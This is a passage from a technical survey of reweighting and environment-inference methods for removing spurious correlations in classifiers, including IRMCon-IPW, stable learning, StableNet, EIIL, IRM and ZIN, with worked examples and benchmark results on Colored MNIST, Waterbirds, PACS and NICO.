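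PACS tests a different kind of change. It has seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), and the classifier is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Qi and colleagues trained from scratch because networks pretrained on the large ImageNet collection have already seen many photographs like those in the test. With pretraining, the differences were even smaller: 82.1% for ordinary training, 81.2% for LfF and 82.6% for IRMCon-IPW. Qi's doctoral thesis, *Removing Bias for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), gives a slightly higher figure of 56.5% for IRMCon-IPW without pretraining. Reweighting images in the three training styles cannot supply examples of the fourth, and the thesis notes that it is unclear how weights could help when the test style is a context absent from the training data.

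All these figures rely on validation data that a user would probably lack. For every dataset, Qi and colleagues chose the best model using a random fifth of the unbiased test set. On BAR with 99% aligned images, that fifth has about 127 photographs of actions in unusual settings, over seven times as many such photographs as the training set has. The remaining test set has about 510 images, so the gain of 2.4 points over ordinary training is about 12 photographs.

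The method needed a further change for Corrupted CIFAR-10. A contrastive loss trains the network to ignore whatever differs between an image and its copy. The copies differ by things like added noise, but noise and blur are the context in this dataset. Qi and colleagues therefore also trained φ to predict the class, using LfF's classification loss. This brings back the mixing of class and context that they set out to avoid, so the gain on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for their central idea.

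### Harm on data that are already balanced

When context and class are independent in the training data, the correct weights are all equal. Error-based methods still assign unequal weights, which can seriously harm the classifier. Qi trained classifiers on versions of the two synthetic datasets in which every colour or corruption was equally common in every class, and tested them on similar data.

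| Balanced training data | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 97.6% | 95.5% | 85.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 82.9% | 79.9% | 64.6% |

When the training images contain no shortcut, LfF's bias model learns the digits themselves, and the images it still gets wrong are the badly written ones. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for a neat 4 and 0.2 for an untidy 4, while the main classifier gives 0.9 and 0.5. The neat 4 then has a weight of 0.09 and the untidy one 0.70, so the main classifier learns mostly from badly written digits.

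The bias classifier in IRMCon-IPW uses only the context features, which carry no information about the digit when the data are balanced, so its loss stays at about log 10, or 2.3, for every image. The same two 4s would get weights of 0.96 and 0.77, and both weights move towards one as the main classifier improves. Qi and colleagues report that IRMCon-IPW did about as well as ordinary training on balanced data. This may be more useful than a few extra points on heavily biased data, because people without context labels usually can't tell how biased their data are.

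Even correct weights can do harm by unbalancing another feature. Qi gives the example of four images of a zero, three red and one green, two with thick strokes and two with thin ones. If the green zero is thin, giving it three times the weight balances the colours but gives thin strokes twice the total weight of thick ones. Qi instead trains on all the images in the ordinary way, then continues training only on those that a bias model confidently misclassified. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned images, this reached 73.1% accuracy on unbiased test data, compared with 66.0% for LfF and 45.4% for ordinary training in the same set of runs. On test data with the training correlation, it reached 89.0%, compared with 52.0% for LfF.

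### Diving and the swimming pool

Qi and colleagues looked through the BAR photographs that IRMCon-IPW misclassified and noticed that some contexts occur almost entirely with one class. For example, pools appear with diving and hardly ever with any other class. When this happens, the method fails in two places.

Weighting cannot break the link between a context and a class if the context appears only with that class, which is a failure of overlap. Suppose a dataset has 1,800 photographs, 300 of each action, and that a pool appears in every diving photograph and in no others. Then p(diving | pool) is 1, and each diving photograph gets the stabilised weight (1/6)/1, or 0.17. Pools now have less influence overall, but every pool in the weighted data still appears with a diver, so a classifier can still use the pool to recognise diving. Only a photograph of some other action in a pool could break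 the link. A few photographs of dives from a sea cliff would not be enough, because every pool would still appear with diving.

The other failure occurs earlier, when φ learns the context. Every diving photograph has a pool, so encoding the pool does not help distinguish one dive from another, and no photograph in the other classes has one. Encoding the pool is therefore no more useful to φ than encoding the shape of a 4. In effect, φ treats the pool as part of the diving class.

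The images that most need down-weighting then keep nearly their full weight. Without the pool among its inputs, the bias classifier may give diving a probability of only 1/6, for a loss of 1.79. If the main classifier has learned to use the pool and gives diving a probability of 0.9, W is 0.94. If φ had encoded the pool, the bias classifier might have given diving 0.98, and W would be 0.16. LfF would probably do better here, because its bias model takes the whole image as input and could quickly learn to use the pool.

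Qi and colleagues call this a failure of the dataset and conclude that only outside knowledge can resolve it. That seems right, because if a pool and a diver always appear together, the labels don't show which one "diving" refers to.

### Recovering the context with a generative model

A second way to estimate the context is to model how the images arise. Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, assume that the label Y and an unobserved context Z together produce the image X:

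X = f(Y, Z) + noise

The function f is the same in every environment, while the relation between Y and Z can change. Their method needs training data from several environments, with a record of which example came from which. (Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Causal inference for out-of-distribution recognition via sample balancing*, instead divide the training images into balanced subsets automatically.)

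Wang, Saxon and colleagues fit a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. It estimates p(Z | Y) for each environment, and Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of each label given the context:

p(y | Z) = p(Z | y) p(y) / Σ_k p(Z | k) p(k)

Unlike W, this is a propensity score in the proper sense. Wang and colleagues use it for matching rather than weighting. To each image they draw, they add *a* images that have other labels but nearly the same label probabilities given their contexts. With m classes and perfect matches, the probability of a label given the context becomes

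q(y | Z) = [ a/(m − 1) + (m − a − 1)/(m − 1) · p(y | Z) ] / (a + 1)

Suppose there are ten digits and a colour indicates one of them with probability 0.9. One match per image lowers that probability to 0.46, four lower it to 0.19, and nine lower it to 0.1, which is complete balance. But each additional match is likely to be worse, so a moderate number works best in practice.

They also prove that the best classifier for balanced data has the lowest worst-case loss over all environments. The proof assumes the environments vary enough that the best classifier for any biased environment does worse than guessing in at least one other.

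Whether the autoencoder finds the true context is a separate matter, and Wang and colleagues state conditions under which it does, up to a linear transformation of the context's statistics:

- The image must determine both the label and the context.
- Given the label, the n components of the context must be independent, and each must follow a distribution from a standard family with k parameters (a normal distribution has two, its mean and variance).
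- Every context must have some chance of occurring with every label, which excludes the diving example from the start.
- These distributions must differ enough across nk + 1 combinations of label and environment, so the number of classes times the number of training environments must exceed nk.

The last condition limits how complex the context can be. With normal distributions, two classes in two environments give four combinations, enough to identify a context with one component. Ten classes in two environments allow nine components.

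The results on two versions of Colored MNIST fit this, although the versions also differ in other ways. In both, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so 75% is the best possible accuracy without using colour. With ten classes, balanced sampling raised accuracy in the test environment from 14.25% to 69.8%. With two classes, it raised accuracy from 10.0% to only 37.6%, which is worse than guessing. Adding CORAL, which makes the features of different environments more alike, raised the two-class accuracy to 57.2%.

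Balanced sampling raised average accuracy from 66.6% to 68.2% over the seven datasets of DomainBed, a standard set of tests with changing environments. Most of that gain comes from the two-class Colored MNIST, and the average gain over the other six is about half a point. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 42.6% on DomainNet, which has 345 classes, but fell from 77.5% to 76.1% on VLCS, which has five. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to VLCS having too few classes and environments to identify its complex context, and recommend their method for datasets with many classes or many environments. The gains are modest, but the comparison is stricter than Qi and colleagues' because Wang and colleagues chose their models using only data from the training environments.

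### Propensity scores from image frequencies

In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) make a much simpler guess about the context. They split each image into low frequencies (broad areas of colour and brightness) and high frequencies (edges and fine detail), and take the low ones to be spurious and the high ones to be stable. A network extracts features from each part, and a clustering algorithm groups the images twice, once by each set of features. An image's propensity score π is the share of images in its low-frequency cluster that are also in its high-frequency cluster, and the image's loss is divided by π.

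This is ordinary inverse probability weighting with estimated categories, and it has the usual drawback. Qin and colleagues' bound on the true error grows with the square root of Σ 1/π², the same sum of squared weights that reduces the effective sample size.

The weights are only as good as the guess about frequencies. That guess suits coloured digits and perhaps birds on water. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, however, several spurious attributes are kinds of noise, which are largely high-frequency, so the method would treat the shortcut as the stable feature.

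Qin and colleagues multiply the weighted loss by a factor α and add it to the loss of an existing method. With ordinary training on Wang and colleagues' balanced batches, the best α for PACS was 0.01. An image with π = 0.1 then has a total weight of 1.1, and one with π = 0.9 has a total weight of 1.01, so the weights barely change the correlation that remains in the batches.

Average accuracy over six DomainBed datasets rose from 72.3% with balanced sampling alone to 73.4%, and from 74.0% to 74.8% when CORAL was also used. Part of the gain comes from extra training images whose low frequencies are mixed with those of other images. Qin and colleagues report a rise from 85.2% to 86.3% on PACS, but this improvement is doubtful because Wang and colleagues had themselves reported 86.1% for balanced sampling alone.

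## Stable learning: weights that make all features independent

Every method so far needs some way to tell the setting apart from the class, whether from a named shortcut, a bias model's errors or a guess about image frequencies. Stable learning instead searches for example weights that make all the input features statistically independent of each other, so nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand. Water helps to predict "waterbird" only because it tends to appear together with webbed feet and flat bills, so once the weights remove that dependence, water no longer predicts the label.

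### Every feature in turn plays the treatment

The idea comes from covariate balancing, in which a statistician weights treated and untreated patients so that both groups have, say, the same average age, and then compares outcomes. This requires knowing which variable is the treatment. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, instead let every feature play the treatment in turn and look for one set of weights that balances all the comparisons at once. For features with values 0 or 1, the weights minimise

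Σ_j ‖ mean_w(X_−j | X_j = 1) − mean_w(X_−j | X_j = 0) ‖²

where X_−j stands for all the features except the jth and mean_w is a weighted average.

Suppose there are 100 bird photographs and two features, webbed feet and water. The label depends only on the feet.

| Webbed feet | Water | Images | Labelled "waterbird" | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45 | 90% | 2.2 | 100 |
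| Yes | No | 5 | 90% | 20 | 100 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 10% | 20 | 100 |
| No | No | 45 | 10% | 2.2 | 100 |

Without weights, 90% of the images with webbed feet have water, compared with 10% of the others, a difference of 0.8. The difference is also 0.8 when water is the treatment, so the objective is 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28. Weighting each image by one over the frequency of its combination of features gives all four combinations the same total weight, and the objective falls to zero. Before weighting, 82% of the images with water had the label "waterbird", compared with 18% of those without. After weighting, both shares are 50%, while webbed feet still raise the share of waterbirds from 10% to 90%. But the effective sample size drops from 100 to 36.

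These weights do not depend on the label, so a photograph of a duck on water keeps its low weight even if it is mislabelled. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure would probably raise its weight instead.

Exact balance requires a strict form of overlap, in which every combination of features occurs. Twenty binary features have over a million combinations. Kuang and colleagues calculate how large the imbalance can be when some combinations are missing and the observed ones are weighted equally. With ten features, "treated" and "untreated" images can differ by 0.5 if a quarter of the 1,024 combinations are missing, and by 1, the largest possible difference, if half are missing.

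They therefore compress the features with an autoencoder and balance the compressed version. They train the autoencoder, the weights and a logistic regression together, with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. To choose the settings, they resample the training data so that the distribution of features with little estimated effect changes. This requires no data from the test environment.

Their real-world test used about 108,000 reactions to a handbag advertisement on WeChat. They trained on users in their twenties and tested on four age groups. Their method predicted likes about as well as logistic regression did for users in their twenties, and better for the three older groups. But its error varied more between age groups than logistic regression's, because the share of likes changed with age and balancing the features does not correct for that. When they resampled the groups to have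 the same share of likes, its error varied less than logistic regression's.

### What independence guarantees

Kuang and colleagues divide the features into stable ones, *s*, and unstable ones, *v*, without needing to know which is which. They assume that the label depends only on the stable features, in the same way in every environment:

p(y | s, v) = p(y | s)

The chance of a label given the unstable features is then

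p(y | v) = Σ_s p(s | v) p(y | s)

If the weights make *s* and *v* independent, p(s | v) becomes p(s), so the sum no longer depends on *v* and the unstable features contain no information about the label. The weights depend only on the features, so they don't change p(y | s).

The assumption can fail on data that look suitable. In two-class Colored MNIST, which has 25% label noise, colour follows the noisy label and so carries information about it that the digit's shape doesn't. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images. Weighting the images to make shape and colour independent lowers colour's accuracy only to 86% but lowers shape's from 75% to 61%, which makes the problem worse. The method can still help when the assumption fails. In one simulation, Kuang and colleagues violated it in a similar way, by selecting examples according to whether the unstable features agreed with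 the label, and their method still gave more stable predictions than logistic regression.

*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to features that take any numerical value. It defines the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of features that predicts the average label as well as all the features together. With unlimited data and weights that make all features independent of one another, a weighted linear regression gives every feature outside this set a coefficient of zero, even if the true relation is not linear. This is because, once the features are independent, each coefficient is the feature's covariance with the label divided by the feature's variance, and that covariance is zero for features outside the set.

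The guarantee in the other direction is weaker, because each feature in the set has a non-zero coefficient under some independence weights but may not under others. For instance, a label that depends on the square of a feature can be uncorrelated with that feature if the feature is symmetric around zero. The theory covers regression and two-class problems, and Xu and colleagues leave classification with more classes to future work.

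### Why a misspecified model needs the weights

With enough data, a model that could represent p(y | s) exactly would learn the right relation without any weights and ignore the unstable features. The weights matter when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relation. *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proves that an unstable feature then gets a non-zero coefficient if it is correlated with the part of the relation that the model leaves out.

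Suppose that a stable feature *s* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the outcome is s + s². A linear model cannot represent s². Suppose also that an unstable feature *v* is 0 or 1 and equals s² in 90% of the examples. Linear regression gives *v* a coefficient of 0.77, although *v* has no effect on the outcome, because *v* helps predict the s² term that the model cannot represent. If *v* stops matching s² in a new environment, the predictions become less accurate.

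In this example *s* and *v* are already uncorrelated, since *v* is equally likely to be 1 when *s* is −1 and when it is 1. Weights that remove only linear correlation would change nothing. This is the main difference between the two standard ways of computing the weights, which Xu and colleagues compare. DWR minimises the sum of squared covariances over all pairs of features, so it deals only with linear correlation. SRDO shuffles each feature separately across the examples, which produces artificial data with independent features, and trains a classifier to tell the artificial examples from the real ones. The classifier's output gives an estimate of

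w(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂) ⋯ p(x_d) / p(x₁, x₂, …, x_d)

A real example gets a high weight if it looks typical of the shuffled data. In simulations with five stable and five unstable features, both DWR and SRDO identified the stable ones better than standard feature selection did. When the true relation was a small neural network and the spurious correlation was strong, DWR failed and SRDO did much better.

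### StableNet

An image has no predefined list of features, and the features a network learns can depend on each other in complicated ways. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to deep networks as StableNet.

To measure how strongly two learned features depend on each other, StableNet passes each through several random functions of the form

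h(x) = √2 cos(ωx + φ)

where ω comes from a standard normal distribution and φ is a random angle. These are random Fourier features. With five functions for each feature there are 25 covariances, and the sum of their squares measures the dependence. A cosine can pick up what a plain covariance misses. In the example above, cos(s) has the same value for −1 and 1, so it behaves like s² and is clearly correlated with *v*.

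Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the network's parameters on the weighted loss, and the second adjusts the example weights to reduce the total dependence over all pairs of features. ResNet-18, which Zhang and colleagues used for photographs, has 512 features in its last layer, or about 131,000 pairs. The network doesn't need the example weights at test time.

A single batch of images is too small to show which features depend on each other in the whole dataset. StableNet therefore saves several blocks of features and weights, each as large as a batch. It combines them with the current batch and optimises only the current weights. It then updates each block:

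Z_saved ← α Z_saved + (1 − α) Z_batch

The larger α is, the more the saved features reflect older batches rather than recent ones. On NICO, results varied much more between runs without saved features, and using more of them also raised accuracy slightly. However, the saved rows are averages over unrelated images, and averaging preserves linear correlations but tends to remove the nonlinear ones that the cosines are meant to detect.

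Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on PACS, which has four styles, VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, and NICO. NICO has 19 categories, each in ten contexts such as "on grass" or "running". They trained on eight of the contexts and tested on the other two. In the first design in the table, the training sources have similar sizes. In the second, one source supplies five times as many images as each of the other two. The third has the same ratio, but the available sources and the dominant one differ between classes. RSC is a competing method that, during training, suppresses the features the network relies on most.

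| Training sources | Dataset | Ordinary | RSC | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sizes | PACS | 79.90% | 85.15% | 84.69% |
| Similar sizes | VLCS | 72.48% | 76.16% | 77.65% |
| One dominant | PACS | 72.93% | 76.06% | 79.66% |
| One dominant | VLCS | 61.54% | 64.33% | 67.99% |
| Dominant source differs by class | PACS | 39.02% | 39.49% | 45.14% |
| Dominant source differs by class | VLCS | 73.77% | 74.81% | 79.15% |
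| Dominant context differs by class | NICO | 51.71% | 57.59% | 59.76% |

StableNet gained somewhat more over ordinary training when one source was dominant, as expected if it removes spurious correlations. The clearest evidence comes from MNIST-M, a dataset of digits pasted onto patches of photographs. With random backgrounds, StableNet and ordinary training had almost equal accuracy, at 97.35% and 96.93%. Zhang and colleagues then gave each digit a dominant background in training and paired that background with a different digit in the test. When the dominant background accounted for 95% of a digit's training images, StableNet's accuracy fell to 75.46% and ordinary training's to 66.11%.

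These designs differ in more than the ratio between sources. To make one source dominant, Zhang and colleagues discarded images from the others. With sketches as the test style, this left 2,858 of about 6,000 training images. The random choice of sources for each class also strongly affects accuracy. On VLCS, ordinary training reached 73.77% with a ratio of 5:1:1 but only 36.49% with the milder ratio of 2:1:1. StableNet did better in both cases, with 79.15% and 49.27%. Because these other factors also vary, the results can't establish how accuracy depends on the ratio.

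Xu and colleagues' theorems don't extend to StableNet because they concern a linear model on fixed features, each wholly stable or wholly unstable. A network can learn a single feature that responds to both ducks and water, and making that feature independent of the others would not separate the two.

### The cost of removing every correlation

Independence weights also remove harmless correlations. Webbed feet and flat bills tend to occur together, and both are good evidence of a waterbird wherever the photograph was taken. Making them independent gives large weights to birds that have one without the other, but does not reduce the classifier's reliance on water in the background.

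When separate pairs of features are correlated, the reductions in effective sample size multiply. In the example with 100 photographs, making feet and water independent reduced the effective sample size to 36. If two more stable features, unrelated to the first two, also agreed in 90% of the images, making all four features independent would reduce it to about 13.

Xu and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the coefficients shows the same problem. One part of the bound shrinks as examples are added, but it is proportional to an upper limit on the weights. The other part comes from errors in the weights, and more data reduces it only if the weights improve.

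With few training examples, weighting to make features independent can increase the error. In *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, Yu, Cui and colleagues (2023) simulated a mostly linear relation with a strong spurious correlation and tested the models in ten environments. With 1,000 training examples, the average error was 0.435 for ordinary least squares, 0.586 for DWR and 0.601 for SRDO. The error of the two weighted models varied less between environments, but only because it was high in all of them. In the worst environment, it was 0.676 for DWR and 0.698 for SRDO, compared with 0.572 for least squares. With 2,000 examples, the three averages were almost equal, and DWR and SRDO had lower error than least squares in the worst environment.

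### Decorrelating only what matters

Yu, Cui and colleagues' reply, sparse variable independence (SVI), has two parts. The first is a penalty on the number of features that the model uses. They prove that a sparse regression can pick out exactly the stable features without complete independence, as long as

|Cov(v, s) Cov(s)⁻¹ sign(β_s)| ≤ 1 − η

for some positive η, where β_s are the true coefficients of the stable features. Suppose there are five stable features with positive coefficients, uncorrelated with each other, and an unstable feature has a correlation of 0.3 with each. With all features scaled to unit variance, the left side is 1.5 and the condition fails. Weights that merely halve the correlations bring it down to 0.75, which is enough. Such weights can be much more even than those needed for complete independence.

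The second part spares the correlations among stable features. The sparse model gives each feature a score μ between 0 and 1, which SVI treats as the probability that the feature is stable. It then multiplies the covariance of each pair in DWR's objective by

A_ij = 1 − μ_i μ_j

For two features that both score 0.9, this factor is 0.19, so the weighting puts little emphasis on making them independent. For a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.91. The two steps repeat, so the scores and weights improve each other.

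In the simulation with 1,000 examples, SVI had an average error of 0.356 and a worst error of 0.415, both well below those of least squares. In a nonlinear version with 25,000 examples, an ordinary network had an average error of 0.249, and adding SRDO's weights reduced it to 0.231. Selecting a sparse set of features without the weights reduced the error to 0.176, and combining selection with the weights reduced it to 0.126, so much of the improvement came from using fewer features.

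SVI loses one advantage of the earlier methods because its scores depend on the labels. If the spurious correlation is strong enough, an unstable feature may initially get a high score, and SVI will then keep its correlation with the stable features. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a result consistent with this. When the unstable features were also strongly correlated with each other and there were 1,000 examples, SVI's average error was 0.706, compared with 0.602 for least squares. With 2,000 examples, SVI again had the lower error, at 0.458 compared with 0.602.

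### Averaging several sets of weights

Yu, Li and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which is to compute the weights ten times from different random starting points and average the results. This works because many sets of weights can remove the same correlations. For a strict version of DWR with *p* features, they prove that there are infinitely many solutions, if any exist, once the number of examples exceeds p(p + 1)/2 + 1, which is 56 for ten features. Any average of these solutions is also a solution. If one run gives an example a weight of 3 and another gives it 0.2, the average is 1.6, so extreme weights become rarer. The method needs no labels, and the ten runs can be done in parallel.

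The table shows average errors over the test environments in simulations where the stable features are strongly correlated with each other.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 15,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.391 |
| DWR, averaged | 0.507 | 0.407 | 0.375 |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.428 |
| SRDO, averaged | 0.392 | 0.407 | 0.418 |
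| SVI | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.409 |
| SVI, averaged | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.340 |

Averaging helped every method at every sample size, but averaged DWR needed 15,000 examples to beat least squares. SRDO got worse with more data, so uneven weights can't be its only problem. Its estimate of the ratio between shuffled and real data may be poor. Yu, Li and colleagues also tried averaging on real house prices, training on one twenty-year period and testing on five others. Averaging reduced the error in most cases.

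### Random weights as artificial environments

Random sample weighting, the method of He, Shen and colleagues, draws many sets of random weights instead of seeking weights that make the features independent. The weights depend only on the features, and each weighted dataset is treated as a separate environment. The weights leave p(y | s) unchanged but alter how the unstable features relate to the label. A penalty discourages the model from using features whose best coefficients differ between these environments. Drawing new weights at every training step keeps the model from relying on a feature that happens to look stable under a few sets of weights.

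He, Shen and colleagues prove that the coefficients of unstable features vary more than those of stable ones, but their proof assumes something close to that conclusion. It assumes that the part of the relation the model leaves out has a less variable correlation with the stable feature than with the unstable one. This assumption can fail. For example, if the outcome is *s* + *s*², weights that favour positive values of *s* give it a slope near 2, and weights that favour negative values give it a slope near 0. The penalty could then reduce the model's use of the stable feature.

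In their simulations, the assumption seems to have held well enough. With ten features, the average squared error was 0.577 for ordinary training, 0.517 for DWR and 0.423 for random weighting. In the worst environment, the errors were 1.153, 0.920 and 0.591, respectively. EIIL, which divides the training data into environments using a trained model's errors, came closest to random weighting. Its average error was 0.476 with ten features, and with 30 features both methods averaged about 0.415.

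## Inferring environments, and a proof that the data cannot decide

Random sample weighting relies on chance to produce environments that differ in useful ways. EIIL, its closest competitor in those simulations, searches for such environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduced EIIL for training data that pool several environments without recording which one each example came from. EIIL divides the examples into two environments, then applies a training method that needs environment labels.

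### Invariant risk minimisation

One such method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 and from which IRMCon-IPW took its penalty. It treats a network as a representation Φ with a simple classifier on top, and looks for a representation for which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. This requires

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

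for every value h of the representation and every two environments e₁ and e₂. For someone who already knows an image's representation, its environment then gives no further information about the label. In practice, IRM minimises

Σ_e ( R_e(Φ) + λ |∂R_e(wΦ)/∂w| )

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w is fixed at 1. The derivative shows whether making all the predictions more or less confident would lower the loss in that environment.

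The usual test of IRM is the two-class version of Colored MNIST, in which every image is red or green. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. Shape determines the label exactly in the ten-colour version, but here 25% of the labels are wrong. Colour matches the noisy label in 80% of the 25,000 images from one training environment and 90% of the 25,000 from the other. Over both environments, colour matches the label in 85% of the images and shape in 75%, so ordinary training will rely on colour more than shape, however much data it has. In the test environment, colour matches the label in 10% of the images.

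Suppose a classifier uses only colour and gives the matching label a probability of 0.85. It is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so the derivative is 0.087 in the first and −0.087 in the second, and IRM penalises the classifier. A classifier that uses only shape, with a probability of 0.75, is equally well calibrated in both environments and has no penalty.

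### Choosing the split that violates invariance most

EIIL starts from a reference model, usually the result of ordinary training, and keeps it fixed. For each training example, it then learns a probability q_i that the example belongs to the first environment. It initializes these probabilities randomly and adjusts them by gradient ascent to maximize the reference model's IRM penalty. EIIL then draws an environment for each example according to q_i and trains a new classifier on the resulting split, with either IRM or Group DRO. With Group DRO, the method becomes a form of reweighting.

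If the reference model uses only colour, the worst split puts every image whose colour matches its label in one environment and all the others in the second. The match rates are then 100% and 0%, rather than 90% and 80%, and the derivatives become −0.26 and 1.47. Shape still matches the label in 75% of each environment, so the new classifier can use it without penalty.

On two-colour Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues report a test accuracy of 13.8% for ordinary training, 65.5% for IRM with the recorded environments, and 68.4% for EIIL. On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the bias-conflicting images in the same environment. Using this split in Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while Group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%. EIIL worked better on Waterbirds when they stopped training the reference model early, which fits Just Train Twice's assumption that networks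 learn shortcuts first. On CivilComments, they used a faster version that separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions, as Just Train Twice does, and worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%.

EIIL depends heavily on what the reference model has learned. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST. When more than 20% of labels were wrong, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the recorded environments. When fewer than 10% are wrong, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the reference model learns shape. The worst split then makes shape look unstable, and the new classifier relies on colour instead. In this range ordinary training did well and EIIL failed. When they programmed the reference model to use only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

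### Two processes that produce the same data

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is not specific to EIIL. Their counterexample has a binary label and two binary features, which can be thought of as shape and colour. In process A, which is the two-colour Colored MNIST, shape is stable and matches the label in 75% of examples in both environments, while colour matches it in 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. In process B, colour is stable and matches the label in 85% of examples in both environments, while shape matches it in 80% of examples in one environment and 70% in the other.

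The table shows how many examples of each kind to expect if each environment supplies 5,000.

| What matches the label | A, first environment | A, second environment | B, first environment | B, second environment | Total under A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 | 6,375 |
| Shape only | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 |
| Colour only | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 | 2,125 |
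| Neither | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 | 375 |

Both processes give the same pooled probabilities, 0.6375, 0.1125, 0.2125 and 0.0375. Without environment labels, we observe only these values, shown in the last column, so we can't tell which feature's relation to the label changes, as we could with the labels.

An image in which only colour matches the label is bias-aligned under process A, where colour is the spurious attribute, and its stabilised weight p(y)/p(y | b) is 0.5/0.85, or 0.59. The same image is bias-conflicting under process B, where shape is the spurious attribute, and its weight is 0.5/0.25, or 2. An image in which only shape matches the label should have a weight of 3.33 under process A and 0.67 under process B. Weighting for process A reduces the share of the data in which colour matches the label to 50% and leaves the share for shape at 75%, while weighting for process B leaves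 colour at 85% and reduces shape to 50%. Each set of weights therefore removes one feature's relation to the label and preserves the other's, and the pooled data give no reason to prefer either set.

Lin and colleagues tested this by building a second dataset, MCOLOR, from the same digits using process B. In its test environment, shape matches the label in only 10% of the images. The table gives test accuracy.

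| Method | Environment labels | Shape is stable (Colored MNIST) | Colour is stable (MCOLOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The training accuracies on the two datasets were 86.4% and 86.3% for ordinary training, 76.7% and 76.6% for Learning from Failure, and 72.5% and 74.0% for EIIL. It seems that each of these methods learned much the same classifier from both datasets and only the test changed, as should happen if the training data have the same distribution. IRM, which was given the environment labels, had training accuracies of 71.4% and 84.9%.

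A compromise between the two features would not help. A classifier that follows shape on some images and colour on the rest can guarantee at most about 45% accuracy on both tests, which is worse than guessing.

### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues show that for any pooled distribution of inputs and labels of this kind, there is another process that produces exactly the same distribution but in which at least one of the originally spurious features is stable.

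The proof swaps the roles of the features. In the simplest case, it first draws the spurious feature x_s from its own distribution, then the label from p(y | x_s), and finally the originally stable feature x_v from p(x_v | y, x_s). By the chain rule,

p(x_s) p(y | x_s) p(x_v | y, x_s) = p(x_v, x_s, y)

so the data look the same, although the label now depends directly on x_s. The proof covers only the pooled data, but environments are easy to add. The random number that determines x_v in the last step can also determine the environment. The relation between x_v and the label then generally changes between environments, while p(y | x_s) does not.

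The theorem concerns what one can learn from inputs and labels alone, even with unlimited data. It does not show how plausible the second process is, and a method can still succeed if its assumptions suit the dataset. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice assume that networks learn the shortcut first, and IRMCon-IPW assumes that contexts look alike in every class. One cannot confirm from the pooled data that the features these methods pick out are the spurious ones.

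Lin and colleagues' simulations show how the assumption behind EIIL affects its results. In these simulations, the stable feature agrees with the label at a constant rate, while the spurious feature's rate of agreement changes halfway through the collection period. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses the time each example was collected.

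| Stable feature agrees | Spurious feature agrees, on average | Ordinary | EIIL | ZIN | IRM, true environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

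EIIL did best when the spurious feature was much stronger than the stable one, which is also when ordinary training did worst. In the first row, where the stable feature was stronger, EIIL did far worse than ordinary training.

### Using the time or place of collection

ZIN needs an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone collected each example. A small network ρ assigns examples to K environments using Z alone. The objective is

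R(ω, Φ) + λ Σ_k [ R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ) ]

where R is the average loss, R_k is the part of it from environment k, and ω is the classifier shared by all environments. The term in brackets measures how much the loss in environment k would fall if that environment had its own classifier ω_k. Training adjusts ρ and the separate classifiers to make this term large, and adjusts Φ and ω to make the whole objective small.

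Lin and colleagues give two conditions under which ZIN selects exactly the stable features. Here H is the uncertainty about the label that remains when one knows the quantities after the bar:

- For the stable features X_v and every possible ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v).
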